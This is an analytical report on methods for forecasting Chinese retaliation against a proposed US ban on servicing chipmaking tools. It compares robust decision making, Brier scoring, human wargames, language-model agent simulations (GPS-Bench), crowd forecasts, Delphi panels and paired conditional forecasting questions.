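Robust decision making is RAND's method for choosing a policy when people can't agree on the probabilities or on how the system works. RAND (2003) introduced it for decisions with consequences 25, 50 or even 100 years ahead. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions, instead of modeling a single best-estimate future. They then search the results for the conditions under which each plan does badly, and look for a plan that does reasonably well across many futures. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

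The next table applies a small version of the method, varying two of the least certain inputs in the example, the value of a fully effective year and the chance of escalation. Raising the chance of escalation lowers the chance of restraint by the same amount, so escalation can reach 45% at most. Each entry shows the range in which a policy has the best average result.

| Illustrative value of a fully effective year | Act now | Stockpile first | Do not act |
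|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Below 1% | 1–8% | Above 8% |
| $10 billion | Below 7% | 7–29% | Above 29% |
| $20 billion | Below 18% | 18–45% | Never |

Two officials who put the chance of escalation at 10% and 25% can therefore agree to stockpile first, provided they both value a year of denial at about $10 billion. If one values it at $5 billion and the other at $20 billion, further argument about Beijing's intentions may not settle their disagreement, because it is about how much denial is worth.

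RAND's assumption-based planning helps a forecaster decide which scenarios to write and what to prepare. It needs no model, but it can't rank the policies. Robust decision making, also from RAND, can rank them and test the combinations of failures that assumption-based planning mostly sets aside. But its results depend on the model and, like adversarial risk analysis, it can't reveal a response that nobody listed.

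### Three objections

If each side has four options at every move, two rounds of two moves each produce 256 paths, and third countries add more. No official will read them all. Grouping responses by the prediction they change removes most of these paths, and the two-round limit excludes later moves. Some combinations are lost as a result. For example, Beijing might escalate while the allies enforce the ban loosely, which would be worse for Washington than scenario 4. Omitting that combination is harmless because not acting is already the best policy in scenario 4. A forecaster should check whether any other combination that seems likely can be omitted just as safely.

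Nobody can know that escalation has a 10% chance, and reporting results to the nearest billion can make such guesses look like measurements. Ranges help because an official who can say only that the chance is between 10% and 25% still learns which policy to prefer. The limits of those ranges are only as reliable as the other inputs, so a forecaster should round them and publish the assumptions.

Without the numbers, officials would still be guessing. An official who bans servicing now, for example, has implicitly judged that escalation is unlikely or that denial is very valuable.

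**Dwelling on retaliation can deter a state from sound policy.** Beijing can easily threaten retaliation and has every reason to do so. Rao (2025), in *China’s Turn to National Security Lawfare*, argues that China wrote its new trade laws partly to signal that it would retaliate, in the hope that it would not have to. A report full of alarming scenarios could add to the deterrent effect of such threats. People also remember vivid losses, such as idle car factories, more easily than the slow benefits of denying a rival some computing power.

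Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate retaliation. In December 2022, S&P Global (2022) reported that American industry observers were dismissing a Chinese official's comments about possible restrictions on rare earths and expected China to avoid a major disruption of trade. That was a reasonable guess for the next two years, but the rare-earth shortages of 2025 proved it wrong.

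The example allows a rough comparison of the two mistakes. An official who omits retaliation relies on the baseline and acts now. At a 10% chance of escalation, acting now is $1.5 billion worse on average than stockpiling first. An official deterred by the threats does not act, which is $8.1 billion worse. At a 25% chance, omitting retaliation becomes the larger mistake, costing about $8.3 billion, compared with about $1.7 billion for excessive caution. These figures are illustrative and don't show which mistake is more common, but they do show that the objection is a reason to estimate the chance of retaliation carefully rather than leave it out.

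A forecaster can also design the scenario set to guard against excessive caution. The set should include restraint and compromise, state the benefits of acting as prominently as the harms, and compare a ban with safer versions of the same ban. It should also count any harm from giving in. If abandoning the ban would encourage Beijing to threaten again, the harm from not acting is greater than the zero entered in most of its column.

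### Scoring the set afterwards

Scoring is possible only if the forecaster defines the scenarios precisely beforehand. "Cut-off" could mean that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States stay at less than half their level of a year earlier for three months. The forecaster also needs a rule for telling scenario 5 from scenarios 3 and 4, since people still disagree about whether tariffs or the affiliates rule provoked China's controls of October 2025. One possible rule is to classify Chinese controls by the reason China's commerce ministry gives or, if it gives none, by the most recent major American measure.

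One common measure is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each scenario's probability and its outcome, counted as 1 if the scenario occurred and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. If the example ended in restraint, its illustrative probabilities would score 0.535. If it ended in a cut-off and a deal, they would score 0.835, slightly worse than the 0.80 from giving each scenario a 20% chance.

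Scoring each judgement separately is more informative. If a cut-off happened and ended in a deal, the 30% chance given to a cut-off would look too low, while the two-in-three chance that a cut-off would end in a deal would look good. One case proves little about either judgement, so the forecaster needs scores for many controls.

The three predictions need their own scores, because a forecaster can pick the right scenario and misjudge the size of its effect. If the ban still had 75% of its full effect in the second year, the scenarios' prediction of 80% would be closer than the baseline's 100%. If it had 95% of its effect, the baseline would be closer, and the forecaster would have overestimated how quickly Chinese engineers could adapt.

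Some of the forecasts will never get a score. If Washington does not ban servicing, nobody will find out how Beijing would have responded to a ban, and only the forecast of a 15% chance of an unrelated cut-off can be checked. The quality of the decision should also be judged separately from its result. If Washington banned servicing without any preparation and Beijing responded with restraint, that good outcome would not show that the risk had been small.

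## Games, simulations and forecasting questions

The servicing-ban example needed a list of Chinese responses and a probability for each, and both came from judgement. Three methods could improve on that. People can play the governments in a game, AI agents can simulate them, or forecasters can estimate the chance of precisely worded events. A method may be good at identifying possible responses but poor at estimating their probabilities, so it has to be judged on both.

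### Games with human players

Games vary widely in how much time they require. In the simplest kind, which takes an hour or two, players read a prompt, say what they would do and explain why. In a tabletop exercise, teams take turns and a facilitator decides the results of their moves. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, note that much knowledge of wargaming stays inside military universities and think tanks. Outsiders therefore have trouble checking whether past games predicted anything.

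One study examines 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the race to build very advanced AI. Three facilitators ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. Each team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing the other teams' choices, and it can keep its own choices secret. The facilitator then works out the results of all the moves together, sometimes by rolling dice.

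Computing power became highly contentious in most games, as teams competed for chips, researchers and data. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized TSMC's factories. This set back American and other Western AI companies and sometimes helped China, if the factories could be restarted. Disruptions to chip supply generally slowed AI progress in the games without stopping it. The designers eventually added separate rules for computing power at a player's request.

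An invasion in "a third of recent games" does not imply a one-in-three chance of a real invasion. The figure comes from the recollections of three people who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also encourage players to make dramatic moves, since even a licence requirement for gallium would use up half of the Chinese government's policy actions for two years.

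Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve recurring patterns in the games, including cyber-espionage, broken agreements and fights over Taiwan. None of them is a mineral cut-off, although China had restricted gallium, germanium and graphite before the last games took place. The game is mainly meant to teach people about AI risk, so its results are weak evidence of what a game about export controls would find. But players were free to choose any policy, and they still did not regularly choose mineral controls.

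Players drawn from the denying side may also assume that the rival thinks as they do. Of the 35 games held in person at a known location, 34 took place in Europe or the United States and one in Singapore. At least 39 of all 43 games included someone with expertise in AI, but a player can know about AI without knowing how China's commerce ministry thinks. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. Playing a foreign government is presumably harder still, and how realistically players do it affects the result, because last-minute negotiations were more common when they portrayed the two countries' leaders realistically.

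This bias can make a game understate or overstate Chinese retaliation. An American playing China might decide against restricting mineral exports for fear of losing customers, as the Biden administration expected Beijing to do, or might retaliate instantly because Washington would. Using a single team to represent China also leaves out disagreements between its ministries.

A game about the servicing ban could be designed to reduce these problems. Each turn should represent weeks, since China has often announced controls within days. The team playing China should include people who have dealt with Chinese regulators, and it should start with a list of China's legal powers and the goods whose supply it dominates. ASML, a carmaker and the Dutch and Japanese governments need players too. Running the game with several China teams, each writing down its move before any discussion, would show how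 much the result depends on who is playing. If four out of five teams cut off rare earths, that is a good reason to include a cut-off in the scenarios, but it doesn't mean a cut-off has an 80% chance of happening, because the teams may share the same mistaken idea of Beijing.

### AI agents as governments

*GPS-Bench* simulated the 2022 chip controls and produced no coalition of American and Chinese actors. To create each player, a program collects an institution's dated public record, including its role, past positions and actions, resources and relationships. A language model then answers as that institution. The designers do not give the model an objective, so it has to infer China's goals from its past behavior.

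In the interactive version, each agent also has private evidence, such as how the measure affects it. Over several rounds, it chooses which other actors to persuade or ally with and sends them proposals. In these it states what it offers, what it needs in return and why acting together would be better than acting alone.

This design may partly explain the lack of coalitions across the American-Chinese divide. An agent built from a record of sanctions and counter-sanctions is unlikely to propose a joint project to the other side. Real governments sometimes break with their records, as Washington did in 2025 when it began easing export controls in exchange for rare earths. That was a bargain between opponents rather than a coalition, but agents that rely heavily on past behaviour could easily miss it too.

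*GPS-Bench* tests its predictions, which many such simulations do not. It cites a review of 35 studies in which 15 relied on plausibility alone. For its scoring, people annotated 679 policy cases. The benchmark scores predictions of whether a measure passes, which of 34 kinds of actor it affects, and whether it helps or harms each one. A separate check tests whether agents reproduce behaviour withheld from them.

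The main scores leave out the action each actor takes, which is what a forecaster of retaliation most needs to know. An agent that predicted a Chinese ban on battery exports could score as well as one that predicted the gallium controls if both identified the same winners and losers. The benchmark sorts actions into 15 types, but one of them, "restrict", would cover both a slow licensing system for gallium and a complete rare-earth cut-off.

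The benchmark uses policies from before 2024 for training and later ones for testing, so the October 2022 chip controls are training data rather than a test case. On the tasks the benchmark does score, a single model further trained on the public record best predicted who would gain or lose. Dividing the work among agents did not improve on those predictions, although the agents' messages can suggest why a result came about.

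The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips would be a better test. Researchers could build the agents from records that end in October, use models trained before then, and ask how Beijing would respond. A good forecast would include both Beijing's threat of countermeasures and its restraint a week later.

### A crowd and a panel on Chinese lithography

In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked a crowd of forecasters about Chinese substitutes for foreign lithography machines. *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) covered production before January 1, 2026 of immersion machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour, about half the speed of ASML's latest model. *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) covered production before January 1, 2030, with a minimum of 90 wafers an hour.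 Prototypes and research machines did not count. Forecasting closed at the end of November 2024.

| Machine | Deadline | Crowd: yes | Crowd: no | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, 140 wafers an hour | January 1, 2026 | 37% | 63% | Almost certainly no |
| EUV, 90 wafers an hour | January 1, 2030 | 45% | 55% | Not yet known |

The first outcome is fairly clear. A Chinese company began mass production only in mid-2026, and The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* described this as the first time. The crowd's forecast has a Brier score of about 0.27 on the scale from 0 to 2, which is better than a coin toss (0.5) but not impressive for an event that was at most 14 months away.

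RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compares this crowd with a Delphi panel. In such a panel, hand-picked, anonymous experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's answers between rounds (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*). According to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the lithography report came out in May 2026 and found that both groups identified similar factors but the panel was slightly more accurate. Only the immersion question had come due by then, so the accuracy comparison can rest on at most one known outcome.

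Earlier evidence on Delphi panels is mixed. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) found that accuracy rose over repeated rounds on questions whose answers researchers could check, and that opinions converged mainly between the first and second rounds. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also from RAND, called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Agreement does not prove accuracy, because experts who have all overlooked a mineral cut-off can converge on a forecast that omits it.

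The wording of a forecasting question can change its answer by years. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that a single prototype might count as a "fully functional" EUV machine many years before factories could use such machines in volume. It instead forecasts large-scale commercial use, based on ASML's history. It judges China's 2025 immersion prototype to be about where ASML was in 2007. From there, ASML took eight years to sell a machine capable of 7 nanometres, and TSMC took eleven to start commercial production at that level. Adding those gaps to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. The same method gives 2037 to 2039 for EUV.

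The crowd's 45% chance of a Chinese EUV machine before 2030 looks high beside those dates, even though a machine could meet RAND's test well before factories used it widely. But the AI Futures Project relies on one company's experience, and it acknowledges that Chinese engineers can copy methods that ASML had to discover. Neither EUV forecast can be settled yet.

RAND did not score either question because the people who wanted the answers were interested in a longer period than was practical for the platform. *Future Indices* describes a way around such delays. CSET's forecasting project, Foretell, broke each long-range scenario into near-term signs, found a measurable quantity for each sign and asked a crowd to forecast it. Comparing the forecasts with past trends then showed where the crowd expected those trends to change direction.

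The hard part of writing forecasting questions is choosing quantities that will stay relevant. In 2022 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, then called INFER, asked 60 forecasters whether Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) would list a new lithography machine on its website that year. Anyone could check the answer, but a series of questions about SMEE would have missed the production that began in 2026, because another company was responsible for it.

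Crowds have done reasonably well on some related questions, including the 2020 question about new American controls on Chinese chipmakers. On another, about toolmakers' revenue from China, forecasters gave the two lowest ranges only an 18% chance, and actual revenue fell in neither, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. These results concern American policy and trade volumes, so they are weak evidence of how well a crowd would predict Chinese retaliation.

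### Paired conditional questions

RAND said its lithography project began with the effects of American export controls, but neither question compared forecasts with and without them. Even a perfect forecast would not have shown how much the controls sped China up or slowed it down. A forecaster would need a pair of questions about the same outcome under different conditions to estimate that effect.

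The servicing ban offers a convenient opportunity, since senators want to attach it to an annual defence bill that will probably pass with or without it:

- If the president signs the defence bill with the servicing ban in it, will Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States stay below half their 2026 monthly average for three months in a row, within 18 months of the signing?
- If the president signs the bill without the servicing ban, will Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States stay below half their 2026 monthly average for three months in a row, within 18 months of the signing?

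Both questions start from the signing, because a question about "adoption" would have no starting point if Washington never adopted anything. They allow 18 months because Beijing might wait until enforcement starts, and the bill's grace period for allies could last 300 days. The baseline is fixed at 2026 because comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would make a long cut-off seem to end after twelve months. The platform cancels the question whose condition is not met and does not score it.

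An official can also use the pair of questions to check whether their forecasts are consistent with a set of scenarios. The illustrative probabilities for the servicing ban imply a 45% chance of a cut-off with the ban, counting the unrelated dispute, and a 15% chance without the ban. An official who accepts those scenarios but answers 25% and 20% needs to revise either the scenarios or the answers.

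Subtracting one answer from the other can give a badly wrong estimate of the ban's effect, because Washington does not choose its policies at random. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose relations are equally likely to be tense or calm, and the ban has no effect on what China does.

| | Tense relations | Calm relations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Washington adopts the ban | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a Chinese cut-off, with or without the ban | 40% | 10% |

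If Washington adopts the ban, relations are probably tense, so the right answer to the first question is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%. If it does not, relations are probably calm, and the right answer to the second question is 16%. Forecasters could answer both questions perfectly and still leave an official believing that the ban raises the risk by 18 points.

The error can also hide a real effect. Washington might adopt the ban only after it had built a stockpile or reached a private understanding with Beijing, and a cut-off would then look unlikely in the cases where the ban went ahead. An official deciding whether to impose a control needs the probability of each response if Washington imposes it, with everything else as it is now. The response function *P*(*r* | *x*) has to mean this probability, which may differ from an ordinary conditional forecast.

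One remedy is to ask the pair of questions twice, once for tense relations and once for calm ones, judged for instance by whether the two governments extend their truce beyond January 10, 2027. In the invented example, the answers would then be 40% and 40% if relations were tense and 10% and 10% if they were calm, which correctly shows no effect. But the truce is only a rough sign of tension, and only one of the four questions could be scored. A condition that is close to random would be better, such as whether a procedural ruling strikes the ban from the bill for reasons unrelated to China.

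Even a well-designed pair leaves one of the two outcomes unobserved, so no single control can reveal what would have happened without it.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Cost | Responses it can find | Evidence that it predicts a rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human game | From an hour or two to a year of planning | Any that players think of and the rules allow | None from Intelligence Rising |
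| AI agents | Cheap to repeat, but each actor needs a well-documented record | Many, though past behaviour strongly shapes them | *GPS-Bench* mainly scores who is affected, not what they do |
| Crowd | Modest for each question | Those the question names, plus any in forecasters' comments | Some good results on American policy and trade; little on retaliation |
| Delphi panel | Several rounds of experts' time | Those the question names, plus any the experts raise | Slightly better than a crowd on Chinese lithography, with one outcome known |

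A game with well-chosen players is the most promising way to extend the list of possible responses, and scored forecasting questions are the best way to assign probabilities to them. Between these two steps, AI agents could replay the same dispute under many conditions, though for now their moves are better treated as suggestions to investigate.

Anyone who will supply probabilities should write down a first estimate before playing a game, and should be able to support any later change with evidence from outside the game. Running the game Intelligence Rising made its three facilitators much more worried about direct military conflict over AI, although the conflicts they had watched took place under rules they had helped to write.
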